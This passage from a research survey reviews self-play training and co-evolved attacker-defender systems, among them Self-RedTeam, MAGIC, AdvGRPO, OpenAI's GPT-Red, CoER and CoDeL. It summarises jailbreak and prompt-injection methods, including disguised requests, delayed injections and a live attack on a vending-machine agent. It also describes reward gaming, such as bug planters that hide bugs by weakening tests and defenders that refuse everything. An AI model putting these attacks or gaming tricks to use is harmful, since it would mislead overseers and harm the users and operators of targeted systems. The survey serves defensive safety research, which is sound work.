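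Training the proposer contributed little. In a test on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, using only the solver's rewards raised the average from 39.8 to 45.4. Adding the proposer's learnability reward raised it to 46.8, contributing 1.4 points of the seven-point gain. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more, since the average dropped to 43.8 without them.

### A model that plants bugs and repairs them

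In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against training loops that use almost no outside material, because a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter might master the language and still know little about real software. Their system, first released in December 2025, trains on working copies of real software projects. It is the closest of these systems to attack training, because one of its two roles is to damage software on purpose and hide the damage.

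The same 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles. As the bug planter, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some fail. It then weakens the tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passed the chosen tests, that the bug makes some fail, and that every altered file contributes to the failure.

As the repairer, the model receives the damaged project and the test changes in reverse, which show what the code should do, but no written description of the bug. The system restores the original tests before it scores a repair, so the model can't succeed by editing them. The system also erases the project's version history so the model can't look up the missing code there. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new and messier bug.

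A planter whose bug fails the checks receives −1. For valid bugs, the reward depends on the share $s$ of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a penalty between 0 and 1. This is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$ and lowered by $\alpha$, so the most profitable difficulty is the same. Wei and colleagues put it at a success rate of around 0.2 for eight attempts, close to the 0.26 that the formula gives.

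The self-play model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a comparison model that practised on the same projects but with human-written or human-selected problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, and the self-play model saw no such descriptions in this training, so its skill carried over to a different kind of task.

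The planter needed detailed human instructions to produce useful bugs. When the researchers told it only to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the repairer learned least from these. The repairer learned more when they told the planter to remove substantial pieces of code. The best results came from mixing these removals with bugs the planter created by undoing past changes in the project's history. Those changes included bug fixes by human developers, so the most successful version of the system also drew most heavily on human work.

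Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using valid, solvable and distinct ones from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than a model trained with full self-play. They attribute the difference to the fixed supply of bugs, which could not change as the repairer improved. The repair-only model also had no practice at planting bugs, which may have taught the full self-play model something about how software fits together. But that practice can't by itself explain the gain, because a model trained only to plant bugs became worse at repair.

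The difficulty reward made almost no difference here either. A planter rewarded only for passing the automatic checks led to nearly the same results. In both systems, most of the benefit seems to come from fresh tasks written by the current model and checked by a program, and little from tuning their difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy success rate gives the planter too little information about what made a bug hard.

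Wei and colleagues also explain why more practice may not keep improving the players in this kind of game, as it does in chess. A chess player can keep winning against a learning opponent only by playing better. A bug planter could instead write a test that passes at random, with the probability that earns the planter the most reward, and nothing the repairer learned would change the score. If such tests were forbidden, subtler versions of the trick would still be possible. More simply, a proposer could choose one narrow kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty, for example by setting longer and longer multiplications. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limited self-play, with tasks based on large amounts of varied real material and a proposer that stays close to its original instructions.

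None of this is yet an attack on somebody else's software, because the planter can edit the code freely, while an attacker usually has to find a flaw left by accident. But Wei and colleagues warn that a model trained to plant bugs and weaken tests could be misused to produce vulnerable code.

### What the verifier contributes

In all these systems, a program both marks answers and selects which tasks are suitable for practice. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two jobs. It trained a proposer to write Python programs and a solver to predict their outputs. In some runs, a gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Other runs accepted any readable task.

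Accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 in every run with the gate, and collapsed to below 0.01 in every run without it. The type of reward mattered much less. With the gate, the solver reached 0.67 even when it earned its reward for agreeing with its own other answers, right or wrong. Without the gate, even a reward based on Python's true output failed, because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output was ambiguous.

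A second experiment supports this explanation. Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a small artificial language whose programs can't give ambiguous outputs. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward fails. That goes further than these experiments, in which a strict gate was enough to prevent collapse with every reward tested.

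When the gate let through 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until the gate let through a much larger share, so it did not reveal the earlier damage. An attacker trained in an environment with a few faulty success checks could likewise learn to exploit the faults while its scores rose.

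For many tasks, no program can check the answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one small chat model both to write instructions (as the "challenger") and to follow them (as the "solver"). A separate reward model scored the solver's replies. The challenger got a higher reward when the replies scored lower, which made the game zero-sum. In some runs the game decayed into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one particular reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help.

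The researchers stabilised the game by adding a quality score to both players' rewards. The original model assigned this score using a seven-point checklist the researchers had written. After self-play, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, while a model given ordinary training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. The original model would win only a third of the time against itself because the comparisons allowed ties. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, though performance fell on some types of request.

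Self-play therefore did about as well as a ready-made set of instructions, but both methods relied on the same reward model. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become. The same limit applies to an attacker that trains against a judge.

### The human inputs that remain

Systems that their makers call "zero data" leave out different things. The table lists what people, or models trained on human text, still supplied to each one.

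| System | Starting model | Starting material | Practice environment | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | None | Rules of the game | Rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language model | One trivial program | Python, with some packages banned | Python's output |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Pretrained coding model | Real code and its history | Working copies of software projects | The projects' tests |
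| Language Self-Play | Pretrained chat model | Written task templates | None | Reward model and written checklist |

Pretraining is by far the largest of these inputs. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single program, which returns whatever it receives, and they note that the model could have started without it. The model could not have written the first useful tasks if it had never seen Python in pretraining.

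Environments contain human work as well. Wei and colleagues do not tell their model which tests exist or how to run them, but their checks accept only test files already in the project, which developers wrote to record what the software should do. The model that plants bugs can therefore detect whether it has broken something only because people had already defined correct behaviour.

People also wrote the instructions and the rules for success. When the bug planter produced trivial bugs, the researchers fixed this with better instructions, which required knowing what a good bug looks like but not collecting examples. Anyone who trains an attacker likewise chooses the targets and decides what counts as a break-in. GPT-Red's trainers, for example, chose the defenders it faced.

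"No curated attack examples" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no human data". Even if nobody chose attacks for training, a model's pretraining data may include security reports, published exploit code and forum posts about jailbreaks. Some methods also bring in examples indirectly. CoER's attacker, for instance, first imitates attacks from stronger language models, which were trained on human text.

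AlphaZero must have found its chess openings through its own play, because it had no access to human games. If an attacker based on a language model arrives at a known technique, it may have rediscovered the technique or remembered it from the text the model was trained on. Even an unfamiliar attack may combine things the model had read. Training the attacker without human-curated data therefore doesn't show that it discovered a technique on its own.

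### Why closed loops stall

In experiments so far, models that write their own practice tasks make early gains that level off and often reverse. Much of this evidence comes from R-Zero, in which a proposer and a solver start as copies of one model and practise mathematics. No program checks the answers. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts agree with that answer.

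*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the stall to repetition that R-Zero's safeguards miss. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble each other, but it compares only their wording, and only within the current batch. The proposer can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. The share of new questions that repeated old ones, as judged by a language model, rose from 71% to 84%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average mathematics accuracy peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to the 42.6% it scored before this training.

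Li and colleagues' remedy keeps a memory of all past questions and penalises new ones that are too similar to them. To compare skills instead of wording, another model first turns each question into a short program that would solve it. Accuracy then rose through all five rounds to 52.6%, compared with 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of skills. The remedy reduced repetition, but the judge still classed 53% of new questions in the last round as repeats. The remedy also relies on two outside models, one to write the programs and one to compare them.

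Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) report in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that the problem starts even earlier. In their runs of R-Zero, nearly all of the proposer's narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of repeated wording failed to detect it. They suggest this happens because no rule ensures that a hard question in words is hard for a reason, as the rules of chess do for a hard position. A proposer can therefore produce disagreement as easily with confusing questions as with deep ones.

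The researchers' remedy is to block a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments available to the proposer in each batch, so no fixed template keeps working. They compare this to the random noise that AlphaZero adds to its choice of moves. With an 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% raised the solver's final average to 43.8%, from 39.4% with ordinary R-Zero, which had barely improved on the untrained model's 38.9%.

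The benefit depends on the size of the model. At 4 billion parameters, blocking 15% added one point, while blocking 25% subtracted almost two. The method also doesn't remove wrong answers. With or without it, the share of the proposer's own answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. To separate the effect of variety from that of correctness, Dineen and colleagues had an outside model check the final questions and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on those that passed. It scored 41.3% with questions from the blocked proposer and 38.2% with questions from the ordinary one, which is good evidence that variety itself helps.

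Both studies ran for only five rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported runs of fifteen rounds, in which all six methods tracked improved, levelled off and then declined. R-Diverse was one of the six, so its remedy appears only to postpone the decline. Absolute Zero was another, which suggests that checked answers don't prevent it either.

In the most closely examined run, accuracy on test problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. The share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight tries also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%. The second decline is more serious for discovery, because a model that became less reliable but could still find the same solutions could make up for it by trying more often. This model lost solutions altogether, and the average number of different correct methods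 it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

Wang and colleagues argue that a loop stalls when its new data no longer contain anything the model has yet to learn. To measure this, they train a small language model on the data from the previous round, $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$, and test how well it predicts the data from the current round, $\mathcal{D}_t$. If $\bar{\ell}$ is the average prediction error, the learnable information gain of round $t$ is

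$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

A value near zero means the new round is as predictable as the old one. In all six methods, the gain fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

The measure looks back only one round, so a proposer that alternated between two old kinds of question would appear to offer something new every time, much like the cycling attacker with two routes. R-Diverse's memory would detect the repetition. Unpredictable nonsense could also score well on the measure unless another filter removed it.

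Wang and colleagues use the gain to give more weight to unfamiliar examples and to stop training when it stays low for two rounds. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the two measures together raised average mathematics accuracy from 50.2% to 53.6%. Stopping alone raised it to 52.5%, so it accounted for most of the benefit. Further improvement required data from outside the loop, which added another 2.1 points. An earlier paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), similarly attributes stagnation to a failure to keep adding learnable information and recommends that self-play systems actively look for more.

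An attacker that trains against a learning defender gets new information that these mathematics loops lacked, because each change in the defence alters which attacks work. Unfamiliar software could also provide new information. But when one model plays both attacker and defender, the attacks and defences come from the same pretraining, so the loop may provide less new information than it appears to.

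## Language-model attackers trained against defenders that learn

A contest between two learning sides is easiest to arrange when both are language models, because one training loop can update them together. Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, needs only a single model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have it play both sides of a game about jailbreaks:

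1. The attacker receives a seed, which is a plainly worded request. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half resemble harmful requests but are innocent.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request or makes an innocent one look suspicious.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, answers the rewritten request.
4. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. These labels set the rewards for both roles, and the training algorithm updates the shared model.

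The attacker and defender each reason before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Because the two roles are rewarded for opposite outcomes, the algorithm compares each reward only with others from the same role.

The attacker also scores when the defender refuses an innocent request, which makes refusing everything a losing strategy. The attacker gets a further reward for keeping the seed's intent, because otherwise it could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender would again learn to refuse everything. The 26,000 seeds come from WildJailbreak, an existing dataset of harmful and harmless requests.

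### A safety theorem and its condition

Let $r(y_A, y_D)$ be the judge's score, between −1 and 1, for the answer $y_D$ to the prompt $y_A$. A score of zero or more counts as safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y_A)}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A$$

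The theorem assumes that a bare refusal, being safe but useless, scores exactly zero. The defender can guarantee itself an average of zero by always refusing, so its average at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender an expected score below zero, the attacker could lower that average by sending only that prompt. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing its strategy, so no such prompt exists.

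The training does not guarantee that play reaches this equilibrium. The algorithm makes small adjustments based on samples of play, and two learners that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as the attacker and the guard did with their two routes. Even if both sides stopped improving, there might be better strategies they hadn't found. At equilibrium, no prompt of any kind would serve the attacker better, but the trained attacker only tries rewrites of its seeds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and they use the theorem mainly as a reason to train both sides together.

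The guarantee also covers only what the judge would score as safe. The theorem assumes that a refusal always scores zero, but the training rewards add points for refusing a harmful request and subtract points for refusing a harmless one. A defender that refused every request would satisfy the theorem's conclusion without any training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a defender will be useful.

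### What self-play changed in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues trained one attacker through self-play and another against a defender that never changed, a comparison missing from Tava's study of narrowing attacks. They used GPT-4o to classify the attacks using a list of 35 known tactics. Against the unchanging defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning.

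A learning defender alone wasn't enough to produce this variety. Without the private reasoning step, self-play gave the least varied attacks of all the methods the researchers compared.

The self-play attacks were also much harder for the untrained model to predict. Their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, was 24.7, compared with 8.6 for attacks on the frozen defender. This is weak evidence of new tactics, because any odd piece of writing has high perplexity.

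The researchers trained four ordinary chat models for safety, along with one whose safeguards had been removed. The table gives results on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seeds.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
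| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 without safeguards | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

Every model became safer, but the disguised attacks still often worked. The four ordinary models made their largest relative improvements on undisguised requests that they already rarely granted. On one benchmark of such requests, Llama's failure rate dropped from 6.3% to 0.3%, a reduction of about 95%.

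Attackers that adapt to the target were harder to stop. Liu and colleagues tested the three Qwen models against X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation. Its success rate dropped from 88% to 62% on the smallest model, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. The gains may be modest because Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges.

To test whether the learning attacker mattered, the researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed set of attacks. Disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded against it 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the self-play defender. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Both defenders had extra training on ordinary conversation. Without it, self-play made the model even safer but cut its win rate on a general helpfulness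 test from 36.9% to 21.0%.

A defender trained on a judge's scores might learn to raise those scores without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and scoring with another, and most safety measures still improved. X-Teaming's results also came from a separate judge. Exploiting the training judge therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

### Separate models for attack and defence

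Sharing one model between attacker and defender saves memory, but both roles then update the same weights. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that these updates conflict, and they train two separate models in alternation. They freeze the attacker while the defender learns, then freeze the defender while the attacker learns.

Wen and colleagues also use a stricter equilibrium than Nash, called a subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to give a best answer to every possible prompt, whereas a Nash equilibrium only requires the defender's answers to be best on average over the prompts the attacker sends. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender could answer some other prompt safely nine times in ten, scoring 1, and harmfully one time in ten, scoring −1. The average is 0.8, so the attacker may have no reason to switch to that prompt. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every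 answer the defender might give is safe, provided a safe refusal is always available. But Wen and colleagues write that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

Before competing with the defender, MAGIC's attacker trains on an existing collection of 8,800 adversarial requests, because ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks. The collection covers twenty known ways of rewriting a harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, supplied the reasoning that leads from each plain request to its disguised version. Wen and colleagues report that the attacker later combined the methods from this training in ways the researchers had not seen before.

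In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft test the same arrangement with GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt against others in its group. Their system, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against a frozen model, then alternates between training the attacker and the defender, switching every ten steps.

The head start mattered here too. When both sides began untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Over three runs each, disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded against the trained defender 21.8% of the time with the head start and 32.1% without it. The size of the difference is uncertain because results varied much more across the runs without the head start.

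AdvGRPO's judge scores several things, including how harmful the defender's answer is and how well the attacker's prompt follows its assigned strategy. The researchers rescale each score separately before adding them, so that a score with a wide spread doesn't dominate the total. Removing this step raised the success rate to 30.4%, again with large differences between runs.

The table compares defenders built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AdvGame is an earlier system that also trains two separate models. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates on different benchmarks, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound harmful.

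| Defender | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 18.8% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 31.7% | 8.1% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 21.2% | 4.7% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer but somewhat less useful defender. That defender answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's own harmless requests, down from 99.2% before training. The rows for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame need caution because Bullwinkel and colleagues took those figures from AdvGame's paper. The table lists 82.8% for Self-RedTeam on harmless requests, but Liu and colleagues report that their own 7-billion-parameter defender answered 96.0% of the same kind of request, so the two versions of Self-RedTeam evidently differed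 in training or testing.

AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests even though the defender kept learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies that encourage more varied word choices. One slightly improved variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. Because an attacker can reword the same trick many times, they suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording. They think the attacker's narrow range may also explain why the defender remained weak against DAN.

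Their results also show that an attacker can become effective without a learning opponent. After training only against a frozen GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter attacker that could hold a conversation succeeded on about 90% of harmful goals. It then succeeded on 82–93% of goals against three small models not used in its training. Uncensored models were willing to attack but were much less successful. One with its refusals removed succeeded on only about 14% of goals against GPT-4.1.

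### Why the defender needs a reward for helping

A defender that isn't rewarded for helping can win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues report an extreme case from a different training method, one without co-evolution. The method made Llama almost perfectly harmless, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. This would have looked like an excellent defence if judged only by attack success rate.

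Chat systems deal with the problem by mixing harmless requests into training and rewarding good answers to them. An agent with tools faces a harder version, because the same web page or email may contain both a malicious instruction and information the agent needs. In *CoER*, the defence against prompt injection, a program checks each run, and the defender receives

$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it completes the task and the attack fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it doesn't complete the task but the attack fails} \\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeds} \end{cases}$$

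These values determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a defender completes 80% of tasks when no attack succeeds, and let $c$ be the chance that an attack succeeds. The average reward is $0.76(1-c) - c$ for attempting the task and −0.2 for doing nothing. Attempting the task scores higher as long as $c$ is below about 55%, so it can still be the better choice when attacks often succeed.

Removing the reward for helping the user can make a defender less safe. *CoDeL* trained one version of its defender without a reward for progress on the user's task. Without it, the share of attacked tasks completed safely fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and the attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. A defender that keeps working on the user's task may be harder to divert to an attacker's task.

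### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a far larger scale, mainly to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions and using tools. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

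Most of the practice tasks began as ordinary exercises for AI agents, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. To turn an exercise into a contest, the system pauses the defender partway through and lets the attacker change something an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result. The attacker receives a goal, such as obtaining private data from a simulated account. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them, but only its final submission counts. The defender then resumes its task. OpenAI already had a huge variety of these exercises, so it could produce attack scenarios without designing each one by hand.

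Programs and language models check every attack, and invalid attacks earn zero reward. Without these checks, an attacker could win by changing parts of the system that no real outsider could reach, and it would learn nothing useful. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the model to translate or rephrase it.

GPT-Red trains against many defenders that learn at the same time. OpenAI calls this self-play, but in this report it counts as co-evolution because the defenders are separate models.

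Wallace and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones. The best-documented comparison uses frozen attackers, which are language models instructed to attack but not trained to do so. In controlled runs with a smaller defender, a learning attacker improved the defender's robustness on held-out tests faster and by more than a frozen one did, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender and revise its attacks. When the researchers matched saved versions of the two sides against each other, later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, old or new, which is evidence that the attackers were improving and not just cycling through strategies.

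The other two comparisons are less certain. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against held-out defenders, and they were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues mention this result without publishing the data. AdvGRPO's attacker, by contrast, trained against one frozen model and still transferred well, though its new targets were much smaller models.

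In preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed as well. Adding more defenders helped, because an attack that beat one often failed against another. The published illustration uses nine frozen defenders, so it shows the benefit of varied opponents, not of opponents that learn.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

The best-known result comes from a replica of a public prompt-injection contest whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

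GPT-Red and the human contestants may not have had equal access to the target. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them, but Wallace and colleagues do not report what access the humans had. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the target. Some of the gap between 84% and 13% may therefore come from GPT-Red's chance to test its attacks.

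A comparison with GPT-5.5 better isolates the effect of GPT-Red's training, because both models could use the same testing tool. GPT-Red succeeded more often when the number of queries was equal, and it also tended to make more queries. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have already trained against GPT-5.1, since its training opponents included a range of earlier OpenAI models.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general. The contest fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, and people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never generates.

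In a second test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, which builds AI-run shops, had installed the machine, and the agent set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Against the real agent, it achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but the test covered only one machine, the simulation closely matched it, and there was no other attacker for comparison.

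In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The result held over three runs each, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had already contributed to several previous models. Those versions found a class of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. It succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6.

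OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and on less than 4% of indirect injections in the contest scenarios. The model resisted all the attacks that human contestants had originally written. OpenAI also tested whether the model had become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and found no such effect.

In a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. Many of the attacks were chosen because they were effective, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Still, they show that the 0.05% figure applies to one kind of attack and doesn't measure the model's overall vulnerability.

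The 0.05% figure also comes from GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training material. GPT-Red could search for new attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights had never been trained against that model. This is like measuring the success rate in the two-route game just after the guard has moved. A fuller test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and then measure again.

### Demonstrations from other models

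*CoER* includes that kind of test, and also shows how much both sides can depend on examples from other models. Its attacker first imitated successful attacks by the Chinese language models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0. The researchers tested each version of the attacker against the same untrained defender. Imitation raised its success rate from 38.8% to 49.6%, and training against learning defenders then produced a larger gain, to 65.7%.

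The defender improved more from imitating examples than from co-evolution. Attacks that adapted to its behaviour succeeded 41.3% of the time before training and 25.8% after co-evolution. The researchers then used their trained attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and recorded 5,760 runs, mostly ones in which these models resisted the attack and completed the task. After the defender learned to imitate these runs, the attack success rate fell to 0.2%. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 39.6% before training to 54.8% after co-evolution and 76.2% after imitation.

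A further experiment separated the two contributions by varying the defender's starting point and the attacks that the teachers faced. The teachers and the amount of data stayed the same. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Defender's starting point | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced co-evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-evolved | 9.0% | 0.3% |

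Co-evolution gave the defender a better start and produced attacks that made the demonstrations more instructive. But much of the smaller model's final robustness came from learning to copy GLM-5.2, which already had an attack success rate of only 0.4% in the same tests.

The researchers then froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the runs in which an injection reached the defender. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a test with old attackers, although all the attackers came from the same base model as the defender. Repeated tries still raised the chance of a successful attack. When four saved attackers each had two tries at every task, at least one try succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

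Attacks from outside the familiar family of attackers succeeded more often. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the success rate was 37.4% before training, 15.8% after co-evolution and 14.1% after the final stage, which used demonstrations. That stage had almost eliminated successful attacks from the familiar family, but it lowered the AgentLAB rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

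### Defenders facing unseen attacks

*CoDeL* investigates why defences fail against unfamiliar attacks. Many standard test attacks demand a harmful action at once, which makes them conspicuous. The researchers rewrote 48 of them so that the harmful action came several steps later, keeping each attack's goal and insertion point the same. Success rates rose against all three existing defences tested, from 6% to 21%, from 8% to 54% and from 15% to 33%. The defences had apparently learned to recognise typical attacks more than to tell whose instructions to follow.

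CoDeL's own attacker is a guided search for such delayed attacks, in which GLM-5.2 proposes methods and writes the attacks. The search records what worked and how long the defender took to fail, and uses this in the next round, but only the defender's weights change.

After training, CoDeL's defender faced two sets of attacks that adapt to whichever defence they target. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the best competing defence. CoDeL therefore kept its advantage, but its failure rate was two to three times the 4.2% on the benchmark used in training. Both new sets also take their tasks from that benchmark, so only the attacks were new to the defender.

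The researchers also tested the defender on 132 delayed attacks that their search had found in a separate run. It did better than the alternatives, which is expected because the same search method produced both its training attacks and the test. Results on the original benchmark are clearer evidence that the evolving attacker helped. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks had a failure rate of 9.7% there, compared with 4.2% for the full method.

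### The systems and the four conditions

All six systems train a defender that learns from the attacks it faces, and the attacker changes too. Five update the attacker's weights, while CoDeL's attacker changes only through its stored search record.

None of these systems fully meets the third condition, because people selected tasks, harmful requests or attack goals for each. MAGIC's attacker also studied a collection of known attack strategies, and CoER's studied attacks that other models wrote. Wallace and colleagues don't mention giving GPT-Red example attacks, but it started from GPT-5.5, whose safety training included attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

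The evidence is weakest for the fourth condition. Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied, but that doesn't mean they were new. OpenAI's claim that it found a new class of attack needs to be checked separately against what others already knew.

| System | Attacker changes itself | Opponent adapts | No curated attack data | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Yes, weights | Yes | No: selected seed requests | Unsettled: more varied |
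| MAGIC | Yes, weights | Yes | No: seed requests and known strategies | Unsettled: new combinations reported |
| AdvGRPO | Yes, weights | Yes | No: listed goals and written strategy instructions | Unsettled: attacks became narrower |
| GPT-Red | Yes, weights | Yes | No: chosen tasks and goals, but no example attacks described | Unsettled: one new class reported |
| *CoER* | Yes, weights | Yes | No: benchmark tasks, with example attacks from other models | Unsettled |
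| *CoDeL* | Yes, search record only | Yes | No: benchmark tasks | Unsettled |

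## Agents that attack software and improve from their own attempts

A jailbreak attempt on a chat model can take just one exchange, while an attack on a program or a network takes many steps and usually fails. Before training can start, someone also has to build a system that the attacker can safely break. So far, researchers have made more progress with agents that learn from their own failures against fixed targets than with agents that learn by competing with a defender.

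### Why software is a harder setting

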